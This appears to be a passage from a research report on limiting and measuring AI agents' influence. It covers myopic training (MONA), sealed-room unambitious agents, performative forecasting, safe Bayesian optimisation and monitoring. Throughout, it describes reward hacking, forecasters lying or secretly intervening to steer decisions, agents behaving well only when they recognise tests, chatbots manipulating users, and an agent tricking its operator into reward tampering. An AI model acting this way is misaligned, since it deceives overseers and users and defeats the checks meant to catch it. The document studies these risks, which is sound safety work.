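MONA has had some follow-up work, but much of it is small in scale. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, lists MONA among the ways to address deception by agents. It also warns that rewarding only the final result of a long task leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained.

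Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rebuilt the software for that environment and examined the original data for neural-network agents. In those data, hacking occurred in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA. This confirms the original result but isn't an independent replication, because Heath did not retrain those agents.

Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack, and the approval was the difference between their estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer.

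That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. More training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

An agent can also exploit step-by-step approval. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit video, with one reward for the finished result and another from a judge who scored each step. After the 30th training update, the judge's scores kept rising while the results got worse. The paper suggests that the agents overused behaviour the judge scored highly, such as inspecting footage and reflecting, and so ran out of steps before finishing the job.

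These agents were not myopic, so the experiment doesn't test MONA directly. The researchers solved the problem by phasing out the judge's scores between updates 20 and 30 and relying on results alone. On three types of task, this gave an average score of 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from rewarding only results throughout. This solution isn't available under MONA, because rewarding results would restore the incentive to plan around the overseer.

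### A sealed room and short episodes

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short-sighted objective with physical isolation. Its theoretical agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who exchanges text with the agent and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

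The agent can plan over a whole episode, but it maximises only that episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so gaining power outside the room can't increase it.

Both parts of the design are necessary. Without the sealed room, an agent could send a message during a long episode and benefit from the result before the episode ended. Without the limit to one episode, it could persuade the operator to do something outside the room that would raise its rewards in the next episode.

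The argument still has a gap, because the agent has to learn how its rewards arise and could settle on a wrong explanation. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both explanations fit all the evidence. An agent that believed the wrong one might try to trick the operator into having someone change the stored number after the episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter conclude from this that "nice" properties of an incentive diagram don't guarantee that an agent behaves "nicely".

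One proposed way to close the gap is to make the agent favour explanations that need little memory to calculate what happens during an episode. Nothing outside the room can affect the true reward during that time, so tracking the outside world should waste memory. The explanation that involves later tampering has to track it, so the agent should eventually reject that explanation.

They prove that if the penalty on memory is severe enough, the agent will, with probability close to 1, eventually stop using any explanation that gives it a reason to influence the outside world. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions during some early episodes, and that it relies on the mentor less and less.

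The proof assumes that the room is sealed and that nobody tampers with the computer. It also assumes that the true explanation of the world is among those the agent considers, which would require far more computing power than anyone could have. The least certain assumption is that every accurate explanation of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one.

Their longer paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), looks for evidence of that last assumption in ten standard test environments for learning agents. Successful agents tended to use larger neural networks in larger environments. This is weak support, as the paper acknowledges, because the assumption compares two explanations of the same world. The safety result applies only after enough episodes, and the paper makes only informal claims about earlier ones.

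The agent can have a large influence even if all the assumptions hold. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter hope that such an agent might propose groundbreaking cancer research, which would change the world as soon as the operator acted on it. They also note that the agent has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not the answers are correct. A convincing but wrong answer could do great harm outside the room, although the agent would gain nothing from that harm. An open-ended agent that sends messages and changes files as it works is not in a sealed room.

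### Systems that only predict

A developer could go further and build a system that only makes forecasts. But forecasts can affect the events they predict, and a system that takes this into account may have an incentive to mislead.

Forecasters are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error. If the forecast has no effect on the outcome, an honest forecast gives the best expected score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that honesty is generally not optimal when the forecast does affect the outcome.

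Suppose that publishing a probability p makes an event happen with probability 0.24 + 0.4p, so L is 0.4. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 40%, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 20% lowers the event's probability to 32% and has an expected squared error of 0.232. The forecaster therefore scores better by publishing a number 12 percentage points too low, because this makes the outcome easier to predict.

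Bounded sensitivity limits this error. For the squared error and an event that either happens or doesn't, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability is at most

L × the forecast's distance from one half.

In the example, this limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the gap. If L is known, the developer can also choose a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as desired. A suitable exponential rule reduces it to one percentage point here. The best forecast is then about 41.7%, and the event happens about 40.7% of the time.

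The drawback is that this rule penalizes the same small error almost 800 times as heavily when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A system trained this way might learn very little about events with a probability near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a strong guarantee penalizes errors unevenly, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks or L rises.

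With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every environment with a given L. When L is small, the smallest gap a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to L. In 948 simulated environments with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities under a version of the squared error. Forecasts therefore stay fairly accurate when the response is weak, but the developer can't compensate for a strong response by changing the scoring rule.

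### Forecasts that come true

Another option is to retrain the forecaster repeatedly on the outcomes that its previous forecast produced, so that it gets no credit for influencing them. If the forecasts converge, the final one comes true, and the forecaster has not chosen it for any further purpose.

But more than one forecast can prove accurate, and the consequences can be very different. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate once published. Under their formula, retraining lowers a starting forecast of 59% to 10% but raises one of 61% to 90%. A difference of two percentage points in the starting forecast therefore determines whether a bank run is likely, even though the system has no incentive to cause one.

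Forecasters may also have a reason to steer decisions. Suppose an investor will fund either project A, which has a 60% chance of success, or project B, which has a 5% chance. A forecaster scored by squared error would prefer the investor to choose B, because B's outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster can report a 1% chance of success for A and 5% for B. The investor then funds B, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false.

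*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) removes this motive by making two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one gains what the others lose. A project that is easy to forecast helps them all equally, so none benefits from steering the investor toward it. If one forecaster lies about project A and the investor follows the more optimistic forecast, the investor will fund A and the liar will lose to an honest rival.

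The paper proves that zero-sum competition removes the forecasters' incentive to influence which action the decision-maker takes, and that no other kind of joint scoring does this. In a simple simulated environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer decisions. The same training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it, faster and more completely than just removing the original incentive.

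These results assume that forecasters can affect the world only through their forecasts. A forecaster that can also act in other ways could give project A a 90% chance and then secretly help it succeed. If the project succeeds, the forecaster's squared error is 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a rival who honestly said 60%. Competition would reward this interference, because the rival doesn't share the benefit.

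Short-sighted training can't easily remove that incentive, because nobody can score a forecast until its outcome is known. If an agent with email, money or access to software makes a forecast about next year, it could spend the year before scoring making the forecast come true.

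## Can an agent's influence be measured well enough to rely on a bound?

Restrictions, limited capability and myopic training may all reduce an agent's influence, but calculating a numerical risk bound still requires a value for L. Li and colleagues could calculate L for their credit simulation because they had specified how applicants would respond. Developers working in a real environment have to find L another way.

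### Comparing deployed versions

One approach is to deploy several versions of a system and record how much the environment changes between them. For any two versions, the change in the environment divided by the difference between the versions can't exceed L, apart from sampling error. The largest ratio therefore estimates a lower bound on L. The true value may be much higher, because the environment may change sharply in response to a version that nobody tried.

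Suppose a purchasing agent has one setting, its order size as a share of the maximum allowed. The supplier's fraud filter closes most accounts whose orders fall in a narrow range that scammers once used. The developer tries ten sizes (the circles below) and finds a 2% chance of closure at each.

```
82% |                         ^
    |                         |
    |                         |
    |                         |
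 2% |---o---o---o---o---o---o-+-o---o---o---o---
       0.1 0.2 0.3 0.4 0.5 0.6 0.7 0.8 0.9 1.0
```

The chance of closure is 82% at 0.65 but 2% at 0.64 and 0.66, so the true L is at least 0.8/0.01 = 80. The ten tests give an estimated L of 0 because the chance is 2% at every size tested. More data at those ten sizes would not correct the estimate.

Tests spaced less than 0.02 apart would certainly find this spike, but the developer would have to know the spike's width to choose that spacing. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of settings. Testing every combination of fifty values for each of three settings takes 125,000 tests, and an open-ended agent has no short list of settings.

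A known L would bound the chance of closure at sizes between the tested ones. If L is at most 0.5, that chance can't exceed 2% + 0.5 × 0.05 = 4.5%, because the nearest tested size is at most 0.05 away. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey describes a general version of this calculation, which also takes L as given and uses data on the models already deployed to bound the risk of an untried one.

### Assumptions that rule out a spike

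If the chance of closure could only rise with order size (monotonicity), measurements at two sizes would bound every value between them, whatever L is. Equal measurements at 0.6 and 0.7 would rule out a spike between them. Measurements of 2% and 5% would still allow a jump, but only within that range. The fraud filter breaks the monotonicity assumption, and a developer who didn't know about the filter would have no reason to doubt the assumption.

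A developer might instead assume that the response follows a formula, such as a straight line, so that a few deployments are enough to estimate it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Lin and Zrnic that splits the error of this approach into sampling error and error from choosing the wrong formula. More data reduces only the sampling error. When data are scarce, a slightly wrong formula can still lead to a better model than methods that assume no formula. That may be good enough for choosing a profitable model, but not for a safety bound, because a flat line fits all ten tests perfectly and misses the spike.

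Estimating a formula also requires deliberate variation. If a lender's model always gives the same score to people with the same history, the lender may not be able to separate the effect of the score from that of the history. Adding some randomness to the scores solves this problem.

Assumptions based on known physical or institutional limits are the easiest to check, because someone can vouch for them. An engineer can vouch for a motor's top speed, and a bank for a payment limit it enforces. The supplier could vouch for its fraud filter but has good reason to keep the details secret. No one can give the same assurance about how a market or a crowd will react.

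### When the smoothness constant is wrong

Engineers already face this problem in safe Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for tuning equipment such as robot controllers without trying dangerous settings. A well-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe. If one of them performs 10 points above the safety threshold, and performance falls by at most 5 points per unit of change, then every setting within 2 units is also safe, and the algorithm can test those next.

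Because measurements are noisy, SafeOpt also needs error margins around its estimates. Their width depends on a second smoothness constant, the RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead of the proper margins. They tested the rule of thumb on an artificial function whose norm they knew, and gave the algorithm a valid L. The proper margins should have kept the share of unsafe runs below 1%.

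| How SafeOpt set its error margins | Runs with a safety violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Common rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Proper margins with the true norm (10) | 0 |
| Proper margins with the norm set too low (2.5) | 1,338 |

They set the wrong value for the norm, not for L, but an L that is too low can lead to the same mistake, with the algorithm treating unsafe, untested settings as safe. If L is very high, the margins become so wide that the algorithm can't certify any new setting and stops exploring.

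Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on L (a maximum rate of change) and a limit on measurement noise. If both numbers are correct, the algorithm never chooses an unsafe setting. They prefer L because practitioners can relate it to what they know about their equipment. They reject estimating L during the process because the measurements needed would already have to be safe.

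Other researchers are less confident that users can supply L. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) considers L about as hard to estimate as the norm, and proposes a way to overestimate the norm from data. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm. These problems involve a few adjustable settings and a fixed function, which makes them much easier than the case of an agent in a changing environment.

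### Measuring influence directly

Economists and regulators have a related question about how much an online platform can steer its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

the maximum, over all actions the firm could take, of the average change in participants' outcomes.

For example, the outcome might be the time a viewer spends on one kind of video. Performative power is a range, like r, because it measures how far the firm could move people from where they are now, not how small a change in the algorithm would be enough to move them that far.

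The ability to personalise decisions increases performative power. In their simple market model, a monopoly has the most, and two firms offering identical services have none. A measurement can therefore go out of date without any change to the system, for instance when a competitor closes.

An investigator can estimate the effect of any one action by experiment. The definition takes the maximum over all actions, so the estimate is only a lower bound on that maximum, as is an estimate from comparing deployed versions.

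Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran such an experiment on online search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. It made the change in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625 after cleaning the data. Almost all were on Google.

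The top result received 43% of clicks in its normal position and 24% when it appeared one place lower. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 44%, and also moving it down one place brought the total reduction to 66%. An investigator who tested each change separately would have underestimated how much a search engine can reduce clicks by combining them.

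The researchers kept the changes mild so that people would keep searching normally. They note that the European Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. Such practical limits also keep the measured effect below the maximum.

Influence also depends on reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a thought experiment in which a site gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors arrive while the site is among the top two results. If Google can divert about 53% of that 70%, it controls about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30% of the site's search traffic.

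Even these measurements don't give a value for L. A search engine orders results by score, so when two scores are nearly tied, a change of 0.001 can swap the results. If that swap moves the top result's share of clicks by 19 percentage points, the average effect measured, L is at least 190. A closer tie would make this minimum higher.

### From a ranking to an agent

A developer could test an update to an agent by randomly assigning each new task to the old or the new version and comparing the outcomes. This doesn't require understanding how the environment works. If the tasks don't affect one another, the comparison would give a sound estimate of the update's average effect on those tasks.

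Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could reasonably assume that rearranging one page of search results didn't change how people behaved in their next search. This assumption often fails for agents. Suppose a new version of a sales agent cuts prices and competitors cut theirs in response. The old version then faces lower prices too, so comparing the two versions would miss most of the effect.

Search experiments also test a short list of arrangements and measure an outcome within seconds, whereas an agent's possible actions are too varied for a short list and their consequences may take months to appear. Performative power is defined as a maximum over possible actions, so measuring it for an agent would have to account for actions such as persuading an administrator to widen the agent's permissions, which a random sample of ordinary tasks may never include.

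### Uncertainty that feedback passes on

Estimates of a system that keeps retraining have another source of error. Each round's data come from a model that already contains sampling error, and the environment's response passes part of that error into the next round.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the average it observed in the last round as its next forecast, and raising the forecast by 1 raises the next average by 0.9, so L is 0.9. After many rounds, errors carried over from earlier rounds make the variance of the forecast about 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3 times the variance from one round's sampling error. A 95% confidence interval that counts only the latest round's sampling error would contain the correct value about 61% of the time.

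Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how to widen the intervals correctly. Their method deploys slightly altered versions of the model to estimate how small changes to the current model affect the distribution of data. Their tests included a system that directs requests to language models and learns from the responses it selects. In these tests, ordinary intervals often missed the performatively stable model, even though they had nearly the right coverage for the best model on the current data.

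The method gives developers a principled estimate of the local slope and its uncertainty. But its proofs assume bounded sensitivity and a response without jumps, so developers can't use it to test either assumption. In the purchasing example, small changes around an order size of 0.3 would give a precise slope estimate of zero.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

A developer also has to know how the agent will behave once the environment has changed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even perfect knowledge of an agent's past behaviour may not be enough to predict this. They assume an ideal agent that knows the exact effects of its actions in the original environment and always chooses the action it expects to work best.

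In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. For those patients, B always works and A works half the time. The AI then meets patients who all have healthy blood pressure because they take a second drug.

For the 60% who would otherwise have had unhealthy blood pressure, the old data don't show how well either treatment works with the second drug, so B's overall success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and A's anywhere from 20% to 80%. Since these ranges overlap, the AI may expect either treatment to be better. Two agents that behave identically on all the old patients could therefore choose different treatments for the new ones.

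More observations of the same kind would not narrow the ranges, but the ranges would be narrower if the new condition had already been common. For example, with the same success rates among patients with healthy blood pressure, an observer could rule out A if more than two-thirds of the original patients had healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition of this kind for when an observer can rule out some action.

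Bellot and colleagues discuss less ideal agents in their summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference. They say that imperfect knowledge of the environment loosens the bounds, while information about how the agent makes decisions can tighten them. Behavioural data help least in conditions that were rare or absent in testing, and an agent that greatly changes its environment may create such conditions.

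Tests are even less informative if the agent can tell them apart from real use. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 10% of real sessions but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. The measured rate will be about 0.5%, and running more tests won't bring it closer to 10%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because invented users and empty accounts look different from real ones, and training may improve the agent's behaviour only in situations that resemble the tests.

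Training can produce this kind of selective behaviour. Chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out the few users they could manipulate. These chatbots were distinguishing between users rather than detecting tests, but the same ability would let an agent behave differently in tests and in real use.

Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying recorded sessions. This may reveal more about the agent's behaviour but not about L, because the people in a recording can't react to anything new the agent does.

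### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, watches the results, and then expands. The data come from real use, so there is no separate test for the agent to recognise, and fewer people are exposed if something goes wrong.

However, each stage measures the response only at its own scale. In the earlier example, everyone else switches to a new file format once a quarter of the agent's copies use it. If all updated copies use the new format, releases to 1%, 5% and 20% of copies will show no switch, but the next release, to 50%, will cause one. This is another hidden spike, with the share of copies as the setting. The developer can withdraw the update, but some tipping points don't reverse.

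With smaller stages, the developer is less likely to go far past a threshold, but still has to wait at each stage for slow reactions to appear. If people take six months to respond, ten stages would take five years.

### Continuous monitoring

A developer can also keep measuring after release and step in when the failure rate rises. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring method that doesn't require a value for L or any assumption about how the environment changes.

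The method works like a gambler who bets that the failure rate is above its target. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each new case multiplies it by

1 + stake × (loss − target).

With a target of 10% and a stake of 2, a failure multiplies the money by 2.8 and a success multiplies it by 0.8. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't make money on average. If the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 10, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs.

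When the failure rate stays above the target, the money tends to grow. The alarm takes about 15 cases at a failure rate of 30%, but about 190 at 15%, even with the best fixed stake (about 0.56). The method adjusts its stake as results arrive because nobody knows the true rate in advance. Timans and colleagues also find that the delay tends to be longer when the problem begins later, because the earlier good results count against an alarm.

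In tests on image recognition and on satellite photographs of changing land use, the monitor kept false alarms within the chosen limit. It took longer to detect problems than a simple running average, but the running average raised the alarm too early in some cases.

The monitor needs the loss after each decision. That is easy to get when the correct answer to an image question arrives the next day, but much harder when an agent gives strategic advice whose effects take years to appear. A monitor also can't raise an alarm before something has gone wrong. In the example with a stake of 2, the alarm can't sound until the third failure, because two failures in a row only bring the money to 7.84.

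### The low-stakes condition

Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much harm a few decisions can do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term "low stakes" for situations where only a large number of an AI system's decisions, together, can have a large effect. Developers can then keep collecting new data and retraining the system as conditions change, because the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm. Christiano proposed low stakes as a simplifying assumption for research and did not expect it to hold in practice.

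Suppose no decision can cost more than $1,000, including all its later consequences. If the failure rate rises to 15% and the monitor takes 190 decisions to detect the rise, about 28 of those decisions will have failed, at a total cost of at most about $28,000. But if a single decision can delete the only copy of a hospital's records, even a monitor that works well may raise the alarm too late.

The low-stakes condition is a form of bounded sensitivity. The change in the agent's conduct is the number of decisions that differ, and the response is the resulting harm, so L is the greatest harm that one decision can add. Under this condition, the environment can still jump in response to a tiny change in an action, as long as each jump is small. The condition limits the harm done while finding out the agent's failure rate, but it does not predict that rate.

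Restricting an agent's interface can keep the stakes low for particular kinds of harm. If the agent can spend at most $500 a day, the limit given earlier, and someone reviews the account weekly, at most $3,500 is at risk between reviews.

An AI system can be unsafe even in a low-stakes setting. The post *low stakes alignment* describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps spread over thousands of days. An AI system could do great damage in that world if people didn't understand what each step was for. A monitor would have plenty of time to raise an alarm, but it would have no losses to count because nobody would have recognised them.
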